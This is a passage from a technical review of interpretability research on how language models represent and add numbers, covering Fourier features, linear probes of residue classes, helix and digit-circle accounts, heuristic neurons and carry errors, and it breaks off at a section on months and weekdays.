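A preference for multiples of ten is enough to produce all three spikes, because a series that is 1 at every multiple of ten and 0 elsewhere has equal power at periods 10, 5 and 2. A spike at period 2 may therefore mean only that 40 is more common than 39 and 41, even if the model doesn't distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

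How often each number appears is also enough to produce the Fourier spectrum in a trained model. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a training corpus with one drawn at random, keeping how common each number is overall. A transformer trained on this text could learn nothing about a number except how often it appears, yet its embeddings had nearly the same spectrum as those of a transformer trained on the original text.

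### Scatter between and within residue classes

A linear classifier needs more than a spike to tell which residue class a number belongs to. It works well if the classes are far apart and the numbers within each class are close together. To make this precise, let *T* be a period that divides *N*. Write μ<sub>*r*</sub> for the average embedding of the numbers with remainder *r*, and μ for the average over all numbers. Let *d<sub>r</sub>* = μ<sub>*r*</sub> − μ and, for a number *n* with remainder *r*, let *w<sub>n</sub>* = *e*(*n*) − μ<sub>*r*</sub>. Then

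$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r} d_r d_r^\top, \qquad S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} w_n w_n^\top.$$

The between-class scatter *S<sub>B</sub>* measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average. The within-class scatter *S<sub>W</sub>* measures how far individual numbers lie from their own class average. Both are matrices because the spread can differ by direction. The trace of each, written Tr, sums the variance over all directions.

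On the spectral side, let Φ<sub>*T*</sub> be the total power at frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T* and so on up to (*T* − 1)/*T*. For *T* = 10, this total includes the power at periods 10, 5 and 2. Fu and colleagues prove two things about it:

- If Φ<sub>*T*</sub> is zero, no linear probe can identify the residue class better than chance.
- Φ<sub>*T*</sub> can be as large as you like while the best linear classifier remains as close to chance as you like.

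They summarize this by saying that spikes are necessary but not sufficient for linear separability.

The proof of necessity starts from the fact that a wave of frequency ℓ/*T* has the same value at every number in a residue class. The Fourier transform at that frequency therefore depends on the embeddings only through the class averages:

$$F_{\ell/T} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\mu_r\, \exp(-2\pi i \ell r/T).$$

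Apart from a constant, this is the Fourier transform of the *T* class averages. A Fourier transform preserves total squared length, up to a constant, so the power at these frequencies must equal the variance of the class averages times *N*:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

A remark in the paper's main text misprints this as Φ<sub>*T*</sub> = Tr(*S<sub>B</sub>*)/*N*, but the appendix gives the correct formula. If Φ<sub>*T*</sub> is zero, the class averages have zero variance, so they are all equal.

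When all classes have the same average, whether a linear predictor can beat chance depends on how performance is measured. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, proves that in this case no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss. Fu and colleagues use logistic regression for their probes, which minimizes a convex loss. But a hand-picked cutoff can still beat chance on accuracy. Suppose two even numbers have embeddings −1 and 1, and two odd numbers both have 0. Both classes average 0, but the rule "even if above 0.5" classifies three of the four numbers correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that AUC-ROC can also differ from chance when the averages are equal.

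### The last digit on a line

For the proof that spikes are not sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single coordinate. Take the numbers 0 to 99, with *r* as the last digit and *m* as the tens digit, and let

$$e(n) = r + Bm.$$

The numbers ending in *r* average *r* + 4.5*B*, and the overall average is 4.5 + 4.5*B*, so the difference is *r* − 4.5. The between-class scatter is the average of (*r* − 4.5)² over the ten digits, which is 8.25. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is 100 × 8.25 = 825 for any *B*. The within-class scatter, 8.25*B*², grows with *B*.

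| | *B* = 0.1 | *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 17, 18 and 27 | 7.1, 8.1, 7.2 | 17, 18, 27 |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.0825 | 825 |
| Power at period 10 and its harmonics | 825 | 825 |
| Best possible accuracy on the last digit | 100% | 19% |

With *B* = 0.1, all the numbers ending in 7 lie between 7.0 and 7.9, and those ending in 8 start at 8.0, so nine cuts separate the ten digits perfectly.

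With *B* = 10, every embedding is the number itself, so the last digits repeat 0 to 9 ten times along the line. A linear classifier gives each class a score that is linear in the embedding and picks the class with the highest score. With ten classes, the highest-scoring class changes at most nine times along the line, so the classifier divides the line into at most ten stretches, each with a single label. One label for the whole line would be correct for ten of the 100 numbers, and each of the nine cuts can add at most one more correct answer. The classifier reaches the maximum of 19 by labelling everything from 0 to 90 as ending in 0 and giving each number from 91 to 99 its own last digit.

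In general, the ceiling is 1/*T* + (*T* − 1)/*N*. For the numbers 0 to 999, it is 10.9%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

### Total power and visible spikes

The theorem is about total power at certain frequencies, while a spike is a peak that stands out from its neighbours. The example with *B* = 10 has that power but no spike at period 10, because its power falls smoothly from 321 at frequency 0.09 to 262 at 0.10 and 218 at 0.11.

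The same formula can also produce a real spike. For the numbers 0 to 999, with *m* now running from 0 to 99 and *B* = 5, the power at period 10 is about four times the power at neighbouring frequencies, but no linear classifier can get the last digit right for more than 11% of the numbers. Numbers ending in any given digit are five units apart along almost the whole line, so any stretch that contains many of them contains about as many ending in each other digit.

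A visible spike isn't necessary either. If we represent the numbers 0 to 99 with *r* on one axis and 10*m* on a second axis, instead of adding them, the power is exactly the same as for *r* + 10*m* except at frequency zero, which reflects only the overall average. There is still no peak at period 10, but a classifier can now read the last digit from the first axis with 100% accuracy, up from 19%. A linear probe needs some power at period 10 or its harmonics, but its accuracy also depends on the directions in which the embedding varies at those frequencies, and the spectrum discards direction when it sums over coordinates.

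Fu and colleagues measure the effect of direction with Fisher's discriminant, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. Call this ratio *J*. It is the largest eigenvalue of *S<sub>W</sub>*⁻¹*S<sub>B</sub>*, and they show that the spectrum confines it only to a range:

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,(T-1)\,v_{\max}} \le J \le \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,v_{\min}}.$$

Here *v*<sub>max</sub> and *v*<sub>min</sub> are the within-class variances in the widest and narrowest directions. Their ratio is the condition number of *S<sub>W</sub>*, and the upper bound equals the lower bound multiplied by (*T* − 1) times the condition number. A high condition number isn't enough to make the classes inseparable, but they can be if their averages also differ mainly along directions in which each class is widely spread.

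### Four architectures trained on the same text

This gap also occurs in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million weights from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They trained a transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward), and two newer recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which update their memory by a linear rule.

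They report probe results as Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

At *T* = 10, for example, a κ of 85 means the probe gets 87% of last digits right. Each score averages 30 runs of the probe on held-out numbers. The table gives κ at period 10 for two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training.

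| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near chance |

All of these models have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM has more power than the transformer at period 10 and its harmonics, but the LSTM's Fisher discriminant is about a hundred times smaller, so ranking the two models by spike height would put them in the wrong order. The optimizer hardly affects the spectrum, but it changes κ by up to 13 points for the transformer, and neither optimizer is best for every architecture.

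The LSTM's within-class scatter has a condition number of 8,569. At *T* = 10, the two bounds on the Fisher discriminant therefore differ by a factor of about 77,000, so the spectrum puts almost no constraint on separability. Fu and colleagues call the failure architectural because an LSTM with four layers instead of twelve did no better or worse. When they added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the condition number fell to 1,048, and κ rose to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Recurrence alone therefore can't explain the original result, as the success of the other two recurrent networks also suggests.

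A poor probe score does not prove that the information is missing. In the transformer trained with Muon, κ was 85.4 for the last digit but 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. The last digit determines that remainder, so reading the digit and converting it would be right at least 87% of the time. A linear probe for the remainder has to group numbers ending in 2 with numbers ending in 7, even if the two groups lie far apart. The probe for remainders after division by 4 reached a κ of 34.9, and those for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance.

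In this transformer, spectral power and probe accuracy rose together smoothly from the start of training, without the sudden jump of grokking. Probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 are also near-perfect on pretrained language models with 124 million to 671 billion weights. The LSTM results are a reason not to infer from the spikes that Llama's embeddings contain usable last digits, but given the probes' accuracy, they are no reason to doubt it.

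### What a model learns about numbers from text

If frequencies alone produce spikes, something else in the text must make residue classes separable. To find out what, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data. In one set of experiments, they blocked attention between segments of text so that at most one, two or eight numbers could interact. In another, they cut the text into short windows and trained on each separately. They also replaced the numbers in each sequence with a sequence of numbers from other documents, which keeps the number sequences realistic but separates them from their original words.

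| Change to the training data | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | chance |

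The spectra hardly differ across these runs, although κ ranges from chance to 85.4. When each segment contains only one number, a model can learn about that number only from the words around it, and κ still reached 45.0 at period 10 and 85.9 at period 2. When the numbers come from other documents, the words don't help, but the model can still learn which numbers tend to follow one another, and κ was 28.8. Neither source alone comes close to the original score, so both seem to contribute. The short windows are harder to interpret because they reduce the context for every word, not just for numbers.

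Two classical methods, PPMI and word2vec, derive word vectors from which words occur near each other. Trained on the same 10 billion tokens, they reached 27.1 and 29.3, and both also produced clear spikes. The transformer restricted to one number per segment did better than both, so its advantage can't depend on seeing several numbers together.

### Addition from scratch, with numbers in one token or several

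A model can also learn separable digits from arithmetic alone, but this depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-weight transformers from scratch on only addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, and so up to three tokens, both optimizers produced sharp spikes and near-perfect probes at periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number and sum fit into a single token, the spectra varied with the optimizer and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

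Fu and colleagues also fitted probes that project each embedding onto a circle and read the last digit from its angle. The probes were 84% accurate on a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% accurate on one trained on three-digit addition.

The proposed explanation is that splitting a number into tokens creates modular addition problems. Suppose a model with three-digit tokens adds 745,812 and 301,450. The last token of the answer comes from 812 + 450 = 1,262, so it is 262, with 1 carried. The token before it comes from 745 + 301 + 1 = 1,047, so it is 047, with another 1 carried. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, including any carried 1, and small networks trained on modular addition develop circular representations. These models also use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them as outputs, so training on the modular problem directly shapes the embeddings.

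Single-token addition creates no such pressure, because no sum in the training data exceeds 999 and so none wraps around. Fu and colleagues point out that the same examples would also be correct modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111.

To separate the effect of tokenization from that of number length, they also trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits produced the usual Fourier spikes and successful probes, while the one that gives most six-digit numbers their own token produced neither. This is better evidence that tokenization matters, but it doesn't completely isolate the modular problem, because the second tokenizer's vocabulary is hundreds of times larger and the model sees each token far less often.

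One step in their explanation is also weak. They argue that the task favours embeddings with high power at period 1,000 and its harmonics, and therefore at every period that divides 1,000. But for 1,000 numbers, the harmonics of period 1,000 include every frequency except zero. High power there only means that the embeddings differ from one another, and all of it could be at periods other than 2, 5 and 10.

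Experiments with other number bases help explain why these periods appear. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16.

| Base | Remainders with perfect probes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

They attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, whose answers together determine the last digit. Addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2, and in base 16 the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies. The explanation fits all three cases, but the theorem doesn't imply the base 16 result. Whether a sum is odd or even still depends only on whether its two numbers are odd or even, so a model could have learned the remainder modulo 2 there as well.

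A model can learn to add even when probes score poorly on these tasks. In one of the two runs on single-token addition with AdamW, accuracy on new problems jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens of training. In the other, it never rose above chance. The probes were near chance in both. The successful run therefore shows the opposite mismatch from the LSTM, since the model learned to add new pairs of numbers although a linear probe could not recover their residue classes from its embeddings. It may have used other frequencies, as the small networks do when they add modulo 113.

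### Separable information and its use

Nearly all of these probes read the embeddings, so they show that the last digit is available to later layers but not that any layer uses it. Fu and colleagues also probed the middle layers of pretrained models on numbers up to 999,999. In Llama-3-8B, κ for the last digit was 99.1 at the number's last token. The information is therefore still present in the layers where computation takes place, but it could remain in the residual stream even if the model never used it.

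*Convergent Evolution* includes only one test of behaviour for models pretrained on text, which compares how quickly two transformers learn addition. One was pretrained on the original text and the other on text with random numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the first learned much faster. The two models have nearly identical spectra, so the spikes can't explain the difference, though Fu and colleagues suggest that better spectral and geometric structure could improve performance on later tasks.

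Separability could explain why the models learn addition at different speeds, but so could other differences between them. The model that saw random numbers could not learn that 12 is close to 13, or that larger numbers go with larger things, either of which might help with addition. A sharper test would include the models with intermediate probe scores, such as those trained with one, two or eight numbers per segment. If separability matters, their learning speeds should follow the same order as their κ. Even then, the evidence would be a correlation across a handful of models. Patching or ablating the directions that the probes find would test more directly whether a model uses them to add, but Fu and colleagues did not attempt this.

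## Competing accounts of how pretrained models add

Researchers disagree about how pretrained models add numbers such as 48 and 37, which requires information about size as well as remainders. Some think certain components compute that the answer is roughly 85, while other components compute that it is odd and ends in 5. Others think the model rotates the position of 48 by the angle of 37, keeps tens and units on separate circles, or combines many neurons that each follow a narrow rule, such as "raise the scores of answers between 80 and 90". These proposals date from 2024 and 2025, and work from 2026 has sharpened the dispute but not settled it.

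### Approximate size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with about 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of new sums right. The researchers multiplied the output of each attention step and MLP by the model's output vectors to get the score that each component alone contributes to each possible answer.

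For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention step in layer 40 favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Other components, mostly MLPs, raised the scores of all numbers close to 108. A Fourier transform of these scores, taken across candidate answers rather than across the numbers in the question, had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

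To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. They replaced a component's output *x* with the closest vector *y* whose scores contain none of the unwanted frequencies:

$$\min_y \|x-y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BFWy = 0.$$

*W* turns a vector into scores for the numbers 0 to 520, *F* takes the Fourier transform of those scores, and *B* selects the frequencies to remove. Waves with periods below about 10.4 count as short, which includes all the peaks described above. The table gives the accuracy after filtering.

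| Filtered components | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs produced wrong answers that were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the short waves from attention produced wrong answers that were off by less than 6. Both results are expected if long waves determine the answer's approximate size and short waves determine its remainder.

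How the MLPs and attention divide the work is less clear. Removing short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points if attention is intact, but by another 51 points if short waves have already been removed from attention. The MLPs therefore also help with remainders, but attention can largely compensate when their short waves are removed. The filters also don't isolate the peaks. The short-wave filter removes every period below the dividing line, over 400 directions in the space of scores, while the long-wave filter removes about 100. In a narrower test that kept only the wave of period 2, the model's answers were still correctly odd or even 99.6% of the time.

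Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums without pretraining. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. Its embeddings and output scores had no Fourier peaks. The smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% without pretraining, but it reached 100% with each of five random seeds when they gave it pretrained number embeddings and random weights everywhere else.

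Pretrained embeddings clearly help, but this experiment doesn't show that their Fourier features are the reason, because the embeddings also contain other information about numbers. The 94.4% accuracy is evidence that a model can add quite well without visible Fourier structure. Conversely, when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication, its output scores had similar peaks, but it got only 75% of validation problems right.

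Zhou and colleagues found the same Fourier peaks in GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning them. When given four worked examples before each question, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10. So were all the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that these models also use Fourier features, though their activations are not public. But any method that gets the last digit right and another digit wrong produces such errors, including schoolbook addition with a forgotten carry.

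### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three pretrained models without training them further: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent each number on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks size. They write the residual-stream vector at the token for *a* as

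$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* assigns each of these nine functions a direction in the model's activations, and linear regression finds it.

On such a helix, a model could add numbers by adding their angles, as small networks do in the Clock algorithm. In the sum 48 + 37, for example, 48 is at 288 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 37 is at 252. These angles add to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 172.8 and 133.2 degrees, which add to 306, the position of 85. The number 185 has the same position, so the model needs the line, or a longer wave, to tell them apart.

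Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by running GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replacing the activation at that number's token with the helix fitted to *a*. They measured how much the score of the correct answer for *a* + *b* rose and compared the helix with other substitutes. The table gives the best result across layers.

| Substitute | Rise in score | Share of the full effect |
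|---|---|---|
| The model's actual activation for *a* | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial in *a* | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than the nine directions in which the activations vary most, although those directions keep more variance by construction. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, and it had no effect when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers in random order. They report that helices and circles again did better than the alternatives for most sizes of fit in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The circles account for nearly all the helix's effect, so the model seems to rely on them much more than on the line.

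They also offer some evidence that circles guard against small errors. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers by adding positions along it. The line fit almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.997), but for answers below 100, this method got less than 20% of sums right, while GPT-J got over 80%.

The helix does not fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers. On three of five other tasks, such as integer division by 5, the nine main directions preserved more of the effect than the helix. A Fourier transform of the numbers 0 to 359 also shows a peak at period 2 that disappears when 360 is included, but Kantamneni and Tegmark kept period 2 because it mattered in the patching tests.

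### From two helices to one

These tests show how GPT-J represents the numbers it has to add, not how it adds them. For the addition itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. A helix fitted to *a* + *b* described the activations there well, and in some layers it restored the answer better than 27 main directions of variation. They propose the following sequence for GPT-J:

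1. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of *a* and *b* to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to form the helix of *a* + *b*.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The second step, the addition itself, is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the angle-sum identities, but they could not isolate this computation. If a model represents all numbers as helices, it may represent a sum as a helix however it computed the sum. The helix of *a* + *b* is therefore good evidence that GPT-J forms the sum internally before it answers, but weaker evidence that it computes the sum by rotation. The Pizza algorithm, for example, also produces correct sums from circular inputs, but by a different method.

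Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". They are most cautious about Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. The helix of *a* + *b* had a weaker effect in this model, which they suggest is because its MLPs have a different design, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. They think the model probably uses a modified algorithm, and that models of other sizes may learn other algorithms.

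### A circle for each decimal digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that a model represents each decimal digit of a number on a separate circle. The number 48 would have its tens digit at 144 degrees on one circle and its units digit at 288 degrees on another.

The units circle is the same as the Fourier feature of period 10, so a spectrum with a peak at period 10 fits both accounts. The tens circle is similar to the feature of period 100 but moves in steps. The numbers from 40 to 49 share one position on it, and 50 is 36 degrees further on, whereas on a circle of period 100 each number is 3.6 degrees from the next. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits are a kind of helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

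A better test is whether 41 and 49 have the same position on the larger circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a related check in GPT-J by fitting a circle of period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, then adding the missing ones. These landed roughly where they would fall on a smooth circle. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95, while on a tens circle it would coincide with 95. This was a visual check in one layer, so it is only weak evidence for the smooth version. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal evidence for the base-10 circles as limited, so it is unclear how much of a model's output they explain.

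### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that a model adds with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the problem and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. They studied all four basic operations, with numbers from 0 to 300, mainly in Llama3-8B.

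For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in layer 24 becomes active because the result is between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to the remainder when an operand or the result is divided by some number, to a pattern of digits such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal operands. No single neuron determines the answer, but more of them support 158 than any other number.

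Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) and the MLPs were enough for the model to do addition. They then ranked the neurons in the 16 later layers by how much patching each one changed the answer. When they set all but the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5%, to their average activation, those 200 were still enough.

They measure faithfulness by comparing the correct answer's score with the highest score of any answer, rescaled so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The arithmetic circuit averaged 0.96 across the four operations before they cut down the neurons. They computed faithfulness only on problems that the model gets right, so it doesn't measure how well the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes.

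An algorithm then compared the problems that most activate each important neuron with the problems each rule covers, and gave the neuron a rule's label if at least 60% matched. This classified 91% of the neurons, but the list of rules is long. It includes 83 remainder rules for each operand and another 83 for the result. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by inspecting neurons themselves, and acknowledge that the types may reflect human ideas of what a rule looks like.

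The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems covered by that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a chosen problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The labels therefore predict which problems the model will get wrong more often after an ablation.

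These neurons are much worse at predicting which problems the intact model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly lower. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons' rules accumulated gradually over training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism, unlike in grokking, where a Fourier solution replaces memorized answers.

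### One neuron, two descriptions

The rotation and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. Both groups examined GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that a small share of neurons does most of the work. With the top 1% active and the rest at their averages, GPT-J completed 80% of the sums. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \Big( c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\frac{2\pi (t - d_{T,t})}{T} \Big),$$

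where *T* again takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the constants *c* and *d* set the height and position of each wave. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas kept roughly three quarters of the performance.

Suppose a neuron's input is a single wave of period 10 in the sum, which peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 8, minus a threshold of 0.9. The wave's next-highest value is 0.81, at sums ending in 7 or 9, so the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 8. It would be correct to label this neuron a digit-pattern rule, as Nikankin and colleagues would, or to describe it as responding to the period-10 circle of *a* + *b*, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would.

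A neuron whose activation follows a wave can also appear to follow a range rule. A wave with period 200 and a peak at 165 is above 0.89 between 150 and 180. It rises that high only once across the sums of two-digit numbers, so the neuron would look like a range neuron, but it would be active again from 350 to 380. Nikankin and colleagues give an example of a neuron that responds to subtraction results between 150 and 180. Subtraction results in their data can't exceed 300, so a wave of period 200 could also explain this neuron. Testing it on larger results would distinguish the two explanations, because a true range neuron would stay inactive.

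Whether the model forms one representation of the sum that later neurons share matters more than whether a neuron is periodic. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for a shared representation is that the important neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 mostly respond to *a* and *b* separately, while those in later layers mostly respond to *a* + *b*. The heuristics account treats the neurons as an unordered collection and doesn't explain how a neuron that is active whenever the result is between 150 and 180 gets information about the result.

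Neither group's account applies to Llama without changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the top neurons in Llama3-8B have different patterns from those they found in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues later traced much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition to 28 neurons in one layer, far fewer than either account would suggest.

### Errors and larger numbers

Several of the accounts predict similar errors. If short waves fix the last digit and the estimate of size is poor, answers should be off by multiples of 10. An error on a tens circle or a shortage of range neurons would have the same effect. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. These results are evidence against addition along a line, which would mostly produce answers that are off by 1 or 2, but they don't distinguish among the other accounts.

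Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore looked at which sums GPT-J got wrong. If it failed to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be most common where the units digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant sign of this and instead attribute the errors to the last step, in which the model turns the helix into scores. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score high. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high, a bias that none of the other accounts predicts. However, the non-significant test doesn't prove that carrying plays no role.

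The accounts' predictions differ more for larger numbers. If a model adds by rotation, it should still get the last digit right beyond the range in which it has learned to add, because waves repeat, but its estimate of the sum's size should get worse. If it relies on narrow rules, its accuracy should vary irregularly, depending on which rules cover a problem. Nikankin and colleagues found that more neurons apply to the problems a model fails than to those it solves, which counts against the simplest version of the narrow-rules prediction, at least for numbers up to 300.

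The evidence for the helix itself covers only numbers up to 99. In GPT-J, number representations jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as a sign that three-digit numbers occupy a different space. All three of their models were also worse at sums of larger two-digit numbers. None of these experiments covers numbers that span several tokens.

### Carries as a continuous quantity

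In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied carries in long sums. They gave their main model, Qwen3-4B, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model outputs one digit at a time from left to right, so it needs the carry from the columns to the right before it has output their digits.

They define the carry potential as the total contribution from the columns to the right. If *r* is the sum of the digits in a column, then the potential at position *p* is

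$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

and the carry is Φ rounded down. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential at the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds it down. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise has standard deviation σ and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the chance of an error is

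$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. Their data gave σ ≈ 0.05. With this value, a potential of 1.51 is practically safe, 1.10 carries a 2% risk, and 1.02 a 34% risk.

Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern. They were rare when Φ was near 1.5 and frequent when it was near 1 or 2, and the formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate (*R*² = 0.80). At the position studied most closely, 93% of wrong digits were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed similar curves with slightly worse fits. σ rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and to 0.25 with five. When σ is 0.25, the risk of error is 5% even at Φ = 1.5. The formula predicts errors more specifically than any of the earlier accounts, because its predictions can be computed from the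 problem before the model answers.

The curve could also have this shape because the model looks only one or two columns ahead. Such a model would fail when Φ is close to a whole number, because a column further to the right often decides the carry there. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such a narrow window. Their more direct evidence for a continuous quantity comes from the activations. In the final layer, states with the same column sum form a path ordered by Φ. Pushing an activation along one of these paths changed the printed digit, and cases near a threshold needed a smaller push than cases far from it. But they illustrate this with four examples, and changes to the final layer act almost directly on the output.

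Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential, and computed each digit from the two. The digit was right 96.0% of the time when they replaced the carry probe's reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% of the time when they replaced the sum probe's reading with the true column sum. The model's final state therefore contains a better record of the column sum than of the carry, which helps locate the failure.

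This formula doesn't carry over directly to short sums. It gives a 50% risk of error whenever Φ is a whole number, however small the noise. In sums of two numbers below 100, the units digits add to 10 in 9% of cases, so the formula predicts that at least 4.5% of answers will be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B gets only 2% wrong, and GPT-J's errors showed no link to carrying. Wen and colleagues fitted their curve to long sums and report that it doesn't hold at the first and last digits.

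They also argue that the digits are not arranged in a simple circle. On a circle of period 10, 9 and 0 are neighbours, so noise should make the model confuse them as easily as 8 and 9. In Qwen3-4B's final layer, the digits instead form a sequence with 0 and 9 far apart. Activations in that layer cluster around the digit the model is about to print, so this doesn't rule out circles in earlier layers. Information about the carry appeared first in Qwen3-4B's attention outputs and only later in its MLP outputs, whereas in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the adding. Qwen3-4B prints one digit at a time and GPT-J prints the whole sum at once, so some of these differences may come from tokenization, and each account may be right about the kind of model it describes.

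## Months and weekdays in Llama, where the visible circles are not what the model computes with

Questions about months are a good test of whether a model computes with the circles in its activations, because two different sets of circles could produce the answer. A model could find the month six months after August by moving halfway round a circle of period 12. It could also treat August as 8, add 6 using its circles for ordinary numbers, and convert the resulting 14 to February. Only the second method produces 14 as an intermediate result.

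### Circles for weekdays and months

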